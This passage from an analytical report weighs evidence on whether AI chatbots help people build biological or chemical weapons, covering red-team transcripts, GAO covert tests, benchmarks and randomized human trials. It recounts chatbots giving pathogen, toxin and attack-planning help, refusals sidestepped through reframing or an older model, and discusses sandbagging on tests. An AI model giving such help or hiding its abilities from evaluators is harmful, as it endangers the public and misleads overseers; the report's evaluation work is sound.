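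That year Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who taught the class, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen. It gave him accurate instructions and told him which raw materials to buy, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. Unlike a transcript, the test tubes showed that someone could obtain the materials. But Esvelt is an expert who could tell good instructions from bad ones, and the test tubes demonstrated what suppliers would sell at least as much as what ChatGPT could add.

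### The transcripts of 2026

In April 2026, The New York Times reported on more than a dozen newer conversations that scientists had shared with it. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. He said it explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment, planned an attack that exploited a security lapse in a public transport system, and answered questions he had not thought to ask. In Esvelt's conversations, Google's Gemini ranked diseases by the damage they could do to the cattle or pork industry, and Anthropic's Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents. Another scientist asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and it gave him 8,000 words of instructions. He found errors in them but thought they could still have helped someone significantly.

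The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt the rodent toxin to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, saying there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act.

Her distinction is correct, but it doesn't settle who was right about the toxin. Esvelt was talking about a biologist, who could fill gaps in a recipe that a beginner couldn't. The outside experts who commented on the risks also distinguished between skilled biologists and beginners. Jens Kuhn, who has worked in a high-security laboratory, thought that the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because they may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai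 in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch. But he too was concerned about experienced people using AI.

Nobody had to carry out the instructions, so the transcripts are weak evidence of uplift. They are much better evidence about safeguards, the subject of the second claim, because a single harmful answer disproves the statement that a chatbot always refuses. In one conversation, ChatGPT declined to model how biological material would spread through the air because the information would be too easy to misuse, and then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. When the newspaper's reporters asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, it refused but offered to continue with an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said it had designed this switch because older models were less likely to give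 harmful information.

Readers can't tell from a transcript how often safeguards fail. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one request in 100, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and can then publish only that one. Esvelt has probed chatbots for years, sometimes posing as a crime writer or an ethicist, and readers don't know how many of his attempts failed. Even a low failure rate is not entirely reassuring, because a determined attacker can also try 300 times.

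A systematic test of safeguards measures how often they work. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across several kinds of harm, and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Such figures let readers compare models and see how often ordinary users' harmless requests go unanswered. However, a model with a low failure rate can still be easy to misuse. If each attempt had an independent 11.1% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 69% of the time.

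### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four supplied information that could help someone plan an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November. Two helped with a car bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped with attacks on the electrical grid, one by drone and one with firearms. None of the tests involved a biological or chemical weapon, so they are not evidence that chatbots can help make one.

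The tests provide evidence about safeguards in general. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, and the investigators used common techniques to get past these defences in less than 12 hours. But companies have built filters specifically for biology, and these may be harder to get past than the safeguards on explosives.

GAO checked the answers more thoroughly than most demonstrations do, through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts. It judged the plans largely viable despite mistakes. One proposed date did not match the intended event, and some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

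It is less clear how much the chatbots contributed. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated these contributions, and Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an internet search. GAO accepted that the information was not new, but said that chatbots could turn it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim is plausible, but the tests do not support it, because the investigators had not timed anyone doing the same work without a chatbot. GAO told Anthropic that measuring such an advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. The lack of a comparison also weakened the MIT exercise three years earlier. A few investigators working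 with only a search engine would have partly provided one.

MeriTalk reports that GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests were too few for statistical significance and reflected only one point in time. OpenAI later took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and gave them to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

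### How a test produces a score

A benchmark, unlike a demonstration, gives every model the same questions and counts failures as well as successes. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is probably the most influential benchmark in this debate. Its questions describe problems in complex virology experiments, often with a picture. The developers tried to make them practical, impossible to answer by searching the internet, and dependent on experimenters' tacit knowledge.

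Each question lists statements, and a person or model gets credit only for marking every true statement and no false ones. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, with internet access. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts, according to Götting and colleagues, who developed the test.

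A score of 22% seems very low for experts, but the strict marking explains much of it. Suppose a question has five statements, and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If these judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

Someone who is right about each statement 85% of the time would score 44%. A model can therefore double the experts' score without knowing nearly twice as much as they do, though it still has to know more than most of them about the questions asked.

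The number of questions matters too. Reflection AI counts 279 questions, of which 172 need a picture. That leaves 107 for a model that cannot process pictures, and Reflection AI reports that experts scored 21.1% on these text-only questions. A score of 44% on 107 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so a five-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

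The New York Times still cited the o3 result in April 2026, a year after the test. Current models would probably do better, because they have improved on most other scientific tests since then. But the main objection to using the test as evidence of danger is that whoever wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong, chosen the relevant details and listed possible explanations, and a higher score would not change that. A beginner in a laboratory may not know there is a problem, or may describe it badly to the chatbot.

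### How scores mislead

A score can be too low because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, a task known as elicitation. A model may do better with web search, specialised software, more detailed instructions or extra training on biological data. SecureBio regards most scores as lower bounds because a motivated user with enough time could probably get more out of the model than a standard test does. Even a simple setting can change a score. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* gives the example of running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort. Testers do not always report which setting they used.

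Safeguards can also lower a score. A model that refuses to answer a question gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered correctly. If a company tests only the version with safeguards, a reassuring result may no longer hold once someone finds a way around them.

Models may also detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio describes this as an increasingly relevant source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively solved. If high scores trigger costly restrictions, developers also have a reason to want low ones. A developer could train its model to do badly on a particular test while the underlying ability continues to grow.

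The most familiar cause of inflated scores is leakage, in which a test's questions and answers end up in the model's training data. The model can then recall the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Test developers try to prevent this by keeping some questions private or by adding a unique string of characters that makes copies easier to detect.

Poor construct validity, which means that a test does not measure the ability it is supposed to represent, is harder to fix. Ho and Berg discuss ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors that its developers inserted into published laboratory protocols. It is unclear how closely these errors resemble the ones people make, and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. A model may do well on such a test and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. Models can also pick up patterns in how people write test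 questions, which raises scores without making the models more helpful in a laboratory.

A test is saturated when the best models score about as high as it allows. It then cannot show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better. Developers can replace it with a harder test and keep tracking progress if some models take both. But a steady record can still be misleading, because AI help with biology might become useful abruptly. SecureBio points to AI programming agents, which became popular very suddenly once they were good enough for many real tasks. Nobody can tell in advance which score would mark the point where help with biology becomes useful.

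### What a low score can rule out

A low score can be more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the knowledge needed for a task can't provide it. But this depends on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous capability, and that a model without it scores low 95% of the time. If elicitation is good enough that a capable model scores low only 5% of the time, a low score reduces the probability of the capability from 50% to 5%. If elicitation is poor and a capable model scores low 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 39%.

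Failing to find a dangerous capability is informative only if the search would probably have found it had it existed. Similar reasoning applies to years without an attack. NTI adds that the test has to be sensitive to the capability, because even good elicitation cannot reveal an ability that the questions do not require.

Elicitation also has to match what users will be able to do. If a model is available only through a company's website, testing the tools and settings the company offers may be enough. Users of an open-weight model can add their own tools and train it further, so testers should do the same. If they test only the released version, a low score doesn't rule out that a modified version could be more capable.

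A high score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, even if the testing was done well. Ho and Berg describe poor results as a good sign and strong results as highly ambiguous. Benchmarks were therefore most useful for judging the danger while models were still bad at them. The best models now do well, so these tests can no longer provide much reassurance, but high scores don't prove that the models are dangerous either.

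### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI examined the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model.

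Ho and Berg knew of nothing published about such tests by four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. The three most common were VCT, LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions often resemble those in a science quiz. Ho and Berg considered VCT by far the most informative of the three, and the only one that models had not largely saturated.

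Ho and Berg could say little about most of the other tests because the companies had published too few details. In one Anthropic trial, for example, people planned how to acquire a weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic had set a fivefold improvement as the level that would indicate significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, which is impossible if the maximum is 100%, and Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores. There may be a good explanation, but outsiders could not tell. Ho and Berg accepted that companies have to keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers, but they doubted that this explained all the omissions, since publishing the range of a score is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

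The tests also largely missed the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. Text questions cannot measure physical skill, and none of the tests established whether an attacker could gain access to a suitable laboratory unnoticed. Ho and Berg did not find these objections decisive, because virologists do not seem to treat physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

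They concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they judged Anthropic's precautions largely justified. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic had promised protection against a danger it could not rule out. The tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, but they had made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

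The problem with this argument is that it may apply to every later model. If a test is saturated, no new model will score low on it, so a company that relies on that test will never be able to rule out the danger, however small. Provisional precautions would then become permanent by default. To avoid this, companies need tests that a harmless model would fail. Ho and Berg favoured harder evaluations and suggested laboratory trials with human participants, perhaps every six months. They warned that such trials can mislead, because organisers may make the task too easy by providing a laboratory or too hard by allowing too little time.

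### What a test report should contain

Outsiders can judge a score only if they know how the testers obtained it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has six parts, and the right-hand column of the table gives a mistake that each part could prevent.

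| Part | What the report should state | A mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question | Treating a quiz as a test of laboratory skill |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Trusting a score from a few questions or a poor grader |
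| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to bring out its ability | Mistaking a refusal for ignorance |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty | Mistaking chance for progress |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they took the test, or why there were none | Believing "better than experts" when the experts were students |
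| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, expected future results, the time allowed for review before release, and any disagreements | Deciding what a score means after seeing it |

If a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. This addresses much of the argument for secrecy, provided the body is competent and free to criticise the company.

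STREAM's developers judged that published model reports often fell short because they omitted basic details of the method. Some companies claimed that a model had beaten the human average without saying how expert the humans were. Others changed a published benchmark without clearly explaining how. OpenAI, for example, turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones for its tests of o3. This probably made the test more realistic, but it meant that nobody could directly compare the score with results from the original version. Ho and Berg made a similar complaint about missing details in an article for Epoch AI, but two of STREAM's developers commented on the article before publication, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

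It would be useful to know how many of the STREAM criteria each company meets and whether the number is rising. But a company could meet them all by fully describing a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions that companies draw from them.

### Comparing one result with another

Different testers can report conflicting results for what seems to be the same model. In 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security organisation, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI convened a working group on this problem, with participants from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its task is to work out which conditions testers have to keep the same and which differences they can report and allow for. The group will not test models itself.

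NTI divides these conditions into the system and the procedure. The system includes the model and its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards. The procedure includes the questions, the testers' level of access, the resources they spent on elicitation, the scoring and the baseline. Changing any of these can alter a score, so scores can change without a new model release. If one laboratory tests a model with web search and another tests it without, their scores may differ even if neither made a mistake.

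Good reporting can reveal such differences, but it cannot show that two tests measure the same ability. One team might test knowledge of virology and another the ability to use laboratory software, and both might call the result "biological capability". According to NTI, the group will point out such cases and identify what further study is needed before anyone treats the results as comparable.

NTI also says that no evaluation measures biological risk directly. Inferring greater risk from a higher score requires specifying who the attacker is and how the attack would proceed, and showing evidence that the capability would ease a bottleneck or make the harm more severe. More knowledge may add little risk if the attacker lacks materials or a laboratory, but help with a failed experiment may add a lot if the attacker would otherwise have given up.

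In one of the group's planned exercises, participants will apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards and release, then examine whether their answers differ because they interpret the evidence differently, imagine different attackers, or use different rules for making decisions. Better tests could resolve disagreements about how to interpret the evidence, but they would do little for people who agree on what a score means and differ on how much risk to accept.

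### The shortage of chemical evidence

Nearly all of these tests concern biology. VCT and LAB-Bench contain no separate chemical weapons test. WMDP has 408 chemistry questions and 1,273 biology questions, by Ho and Berg's count. The conversations given to the New York Times were mainly about pathogens, and NTI's group deals only with biological misuse. Some developers test for chemical risks, and Reflection AI treats chemical weapons separately in its report on Beam. But the most famous chemical demonstration is still the one by Urbina and colleagues, which used a specialised design tool and came out before ChatGPT.

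This gap is strange because written tests might be more informative about chemistry than about biology. If Danzig is right that chemical weapons depend less on hands-on skill than biological ones, a model's ability to write and correct instructions is closer to what a chemical attacker would need, and a good score would be more worrying. The WMDP questions cannot test this ability because they mostly ask for textbook knowledge and do not require the model to work out why a procedure failed. A chemical counterpart to VCT could test it for far less than a laboratory trial would cost.

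## What have controlled trials with human participants found?

Test scores measure what an AI model can do by itself. To learn whether it helps people, researchers have to compare people given the model with people denied it. In the largest laboratory trial of this kind, chatbots did not significantly help beginners finish a difficult series of biological tasks. In a study of computer-based biology tasks, beginners with chatbots did far better than those without. Both studies used models from about mid-2025, so better models in one study are unlikely to explain the different results.

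### How a trial works

The organisers assign participants to groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the most able might choose the chatbot, and nobody could tell whether better results came from their ability or from the chatbot. One group, the baseline, does the same work without the chatbot, usually with ordinary internet access. The people who mark the results should not know which group produced them (this is called blinding), because a marker who expects chatbots to help may give their users higher marks.

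The organisers should also name the main outcome before they see any results. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If the chatbot has no effect, a team that compares two groups on 20 unrelated measures still has a 64% chance of finding at least one such difference. If the team picks its main outcome afterwards, it can present that chance difference as its main finding.

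*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as its main term because the term does not specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. A headline such as "no uplift found" means little unless readers know who took part, what tasks they were given and what the comparison group had instead.

### The planning exercises of 2024

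The first public trials asked people to write plans. RAND's 45 participants worked in 15 teams, each assigned to work with or without a chatbot. The effective sample size was therefore closer to 15 than to 45, which is too small to detect anything but a very large effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper that also reviews earlier studies, reports a p-value of 0.64 for the gap between RAND's teams with and without a chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in 64% of such exercises.

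OpenAI's exercise, which Walsh used in his chain model, included 50 experts and 50 students. Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Both exercises are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are obsolete and no participant had to carry out a plan.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site ran a trial between June and August 2025, and the results surprised most of the forecasters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour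 sessions.

The chatbots were the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants could use newer models, including GPT-5, as the companies released them.

Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedures and equipment to use. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Assessors received the samples in mixed batches and did not know which group had produced each one.

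Four people with chatbots and five without chatbots completed all three core tasks. The table shows the success rates for each task, taken from Active Site's own summary.

| Task | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
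| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), but chatbot users succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of chatbot users and 63% of the others succeeded, a significant difference. This comparison deserves less weight because having a chatbot may have affected who kept attending, and because testing several tasks makes it more likely that one result will be significant by chance.

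Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots either reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

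The same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together. Cubing 1.42 to get 2.9 would repeat the mistake of treating the steps in a chain as unrelated. Able people tend to succeed at several tasks, and there was no sign that the chatbots helped people finish the DNA task.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the chatbot group for 21 of them. Nobody can complete a late step without completing the earlier ones, so many of these 21 results reflect the same few people getting further, which makes them weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

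Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 chatbots gave beginners no large advantage in finishing difficult laboratory work but may have helped a little. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Their conclusion is fair, though the evidence for a benefit comes mostly from secondary results.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers had simplified the DNA task. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for technical help.

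The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, helped fund the trial. An independent statistician did the randomization, the team registered the main outcome in advance, and the analysis code is public, which reduces the worry that the funding affected the result.

### What the trial could have missed

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site's organisers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. With 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. The actual completion rates were so low that the trial had much less power than planned.

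Suppose chatbots really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The true gap would be 6.6 percentage points, but with 76 people per group the observed gap would vary by chance around that value, with a standard deviation of

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 76) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 points. A conventional two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, would require an observed gap of about 9.5 points. This is 2.9 points more than the true gap, or 0.6 standard deviations, and chance produces a result that far above the average only about 27% of the time. The trial would therefore have missed a real doubling almost three times out of four. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the organisers would have needed about 320 people per group.

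The trial actually used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. By the same approximation, this raises the power to about 39% and lowers the required size to about 250 per group. In a similar calculation, Hong and colleagues put the power at 36% for a doubling of the odds of success. Five members of the internet group finished, so 13 members of the chatbot group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant.

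The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't show that chatbots had no effect. The completion rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling. A fivefold improvement, the level Anthropic had set for its planning trial, is well outside the interval, although Anthropic's task was different. The result should reassure people who feared that the chatbots of 2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who would worry about a doubling. Active Site suitably claims only that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

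Smaller laboratory studies can't settle the question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. Five participants had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet, according to *Press the Red Button, Dave*, a commentary on the study. Three of the five ChatGPT users finished a three-day task with bacteria on their first attempt, compared with one of the other five.

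This threefold difference could be due to chance. If four of the ten participants were going to finish anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. The Los Alamos team considered the sample too small for statistical conclusions. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants. The two results do not really conflict, because neither study could have distinguished a substantial benefit from none.

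### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave 57 beginners hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Chatbots raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

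Zhang and colleagues describe the chatbot users as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. The ratio of the accuracies themselves is about 3.4. This is still a large effect, and the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

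On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with chatbots scored 28%, beginners without them 5%, and experts without AI 22%. The comparison with experts favors the beginners, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background took the question-based tests, alternating between working with and without chatbots rather than in a random order. Some participants had experience testing AI models, which may have made them better than average at using chatbots.

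On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than people using models. On one molecular biology test, it scored 49%, while beginners with chatbots scored 25%. The beginners seem to have asked poor questions or rejected good answers often enough to lose much of the benefit. Users with more practice might therefore gain more than the study measured.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 90% of the chatbot users gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is evidence about the second of the five claims, whether models will answer. Active Site's trial could not address that claim because its models had no filters. But the requests in Zhang and colleagues' study came from test questions, so they may look more innocent than an attacker's requests.

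### Why the two kinds of study disagree

In a computer-based test, participants can copy the written problem into a chatbot and submit the answer without fully understanding either. In a laboratory, they have to notice that something is wrong, describe it and carry out the advice by hand. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot users came to see the chatbots as less helpful, while people without chatbots increasingly believed that they would have helped.

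Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than in a test, because a wrong choice of material can waste days rather than lose one mark. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues found that the chatbots often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants using chatbots requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The chatbots seemed more useful for growing cells, where a beginner mainly needs clear step-by-step instructions.

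While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on a piece of equipment that had no red button. An expert would have ignored the instruction, but it confused the beginners considerably.

One exception in the computer-based study suggests another explanation. In a long virology exercise, beginners scored 58% without chatbots and 53% with them, a difference too small to mean much. All of them had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage, because chatbots help people find the right source. If so, chatbots might add less wherever good instructions are already available. This is tentative because the organisers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

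The studies' different measures of success also widened the gap between their results. A participant in Active Site's trial who completed two core tasks but failed the third counted as a failure on the main outcome, while the computer-based study gave credit for each correct answer. The results are somewhat closer on individual laboratory tasks, where the pooled estimate of 1.42 has an upper limit of 2.62. But part of the difference is probably real. The computer-based study is better evidence about help with reading, planning and design, while Active Site's trial is better evidence about whether beginners can do the physical work.

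### Amazon's framework

Each of these studies defines a beginner, a relevant task and a meaningful improvement differently. Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers define all three before a study begins. Their framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and their test of it on an unreleased AI model is one of the few sources of trial evidence about chemistry.

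Gupta and colleagues require non-experts in chemistry or biology to have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not completed a degree in the subject. They exclude people with less education because such people probably could not act on a model's advice. They exclude experts partly because they think including them would inflate the measured effect. This reason is unconvincing for a randomised trial, where both groups would contain experts. Their better reason is that companies' safety policies mostly concern whether a model makes additional people dangerous, and experts may be dangerous already.

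The threats have to be serious, meaning attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties, and the study has to cover the main steps from obtaining resources to avoiding detection. Amazon's study gave participants a fictional attacker, weapon and target, so it did not test whether the model would have helped them choose these. The nuclear scenario was different because it concerned the theft and smuggling of material rather than an attack.

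Experts then scored each step of the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Uplift counts as material if the improvement on at least one score is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and is at least 10% of the scale. It also has to appear both when people use the model to create a plan and when they use it to revise an existing one. Gupta and colleagues call these generative uplift and revisionist uplift.

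To measure the two separately, Amazon divided the participants into three groups. One group used the model from the start to write plans. Another wrote plans with only the internet. The third did the same, then returned for a second session of four hours to improve their plans with the model.

The distinction between creating and revising a plan is useful because an attacker may already have a plan and want to find its weaknesses. In at least one field, creating and revising plans produced significant changes in opposite directions. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement in the second session may have come from the extra time. A fourth group with a second session but no model would have separated the effect of the model from that of the extra time.

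The study had 527 participants. Experts scored their plans without knowing which plans the model had influenced. The results differed by field.

| Field | Material uplift? | What else the scores showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | Revised plans improved on practical matters, close to the threshold, but not on science |
| Biological | No | The least sign of uplift of the four fields |
| Radiological (weapons that expose people to radiation) | Yes | Plans written with the model from the beginning were technically better |
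| Nuclear | No | Experts rated 26% of the model's instruction as expert-level |

Even the radiological finding is less clear than it seems, because material uplift is supposed to require improvement in both new and revised plans, and Gupta and colleagues describe a significant technical improvement only in new ones. They also describe the result as only slightly above the threshold. Still, the finding shows that a study of this design can detect an effect, which makes the negative results for biology and chemistry somewhat more informative.

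However, each field had only about 45 people per group, and requiring a result to meet several conditions at once makes false alarms rare but real effects easier to miss. The biological and chemical results are therefore evidence against a large improvement in written plans, but they don't prove that the model gave no help.

The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases but only 19% of the biological ones. Yet the chemical plans were not technically better than those written with the internet alone. If Danzig is right that a trained chemist can work from a recipe, one might expect good written advice to matter more in chemistry. The chemical plans may have been no better because participants found equally good advice online.

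Gupta and colleagues also compared the plans with past plots. Of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 (26%) reached the point of use. Technical experts gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average chance of only 7%. For radiological plots, the historical figure was 3 of 42 (7%), and the experts gave the plans 23%. But this comparison does not measure uplift, because it leaves out the plans written without the model, which might also have exceeded the historical radiological figure. The experts' percentages are also opinions about plans nobody carried out, so they may not be comparable with the frequency of real events.

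### What is the model compared with?

Active Site's trial and the computer-based study both tried to remove AI from the baseline by blocking or disabling the AI-written summaries that now appear in ordinary web searches. This is the right choice for measuring what AI as a whole adds, but few people still search the web without those summaries. A company deciding whether to release one more model may instead want to know how much that model would add to the AI tools people already have.

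| Baseline | Question the trial can answer |
|---|---|
| The internet without AI | How much does AI help at all? |
| A model that is already public | How much would releasing this model add? |
| All of a company's public models | What could an employee gain from an unreleased model? |

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of beginners complete a task with the internet alone, 10% with an existing free model and 11% with a new one. Beginners using the new model succeed 5.5 times as often as those with the internet alone, but only 1.1 times as often as those using the existing model. Both ratios are correct, so a report that gives only one can make the new model look dangerous or harmless, depending on which it gives.

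Reflection AI compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 for five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. None had a scientific education or did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans. The Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4.

One Kimi K3 user accounted for almost the entire difference between the two groups' average scores. That person scored 56 points, and without them the Kimi K3 average falls to 1.1. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The trial is weak evidence that Beam helps less than Kimi K3, as Reflection AI acknowledges.

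Reflection AI nevertheless concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift in biology. A trial in which everyone used AI can't establish this. Unaided people cannot score below zero, so it is reasonable to conclude that the models hardly helped the typical participant, but the danger may come from the few who do well. Even if 26% of beginners could write a good plan with Beam, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that none of ten would do so. The Kimi K3 user's score of 56 points is worrying if unaided beginners almost never produce such a plan, but it isn't evidence of uplift if that participant would have done as well with a search engine. Only a group without AI could show which is true.

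The third baseline in the table matters because employees may use a model before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends controlled experiments to test whether internal models give expert-level help with weapons development beyond what public models and other sources provide. If the gain is negligible, a dishonest employee has little reason to prefer the internal model, although public models might still be dangerous.

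### Beginners or experts?

Critics say that trials study the wrong people by focusing on beginners. The definition of a beginner also varies between trials.

| Study | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, half of them from biology-related fields |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Employees of a national laboratory without laboratory experience |
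| Zhang and colleagues | People who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
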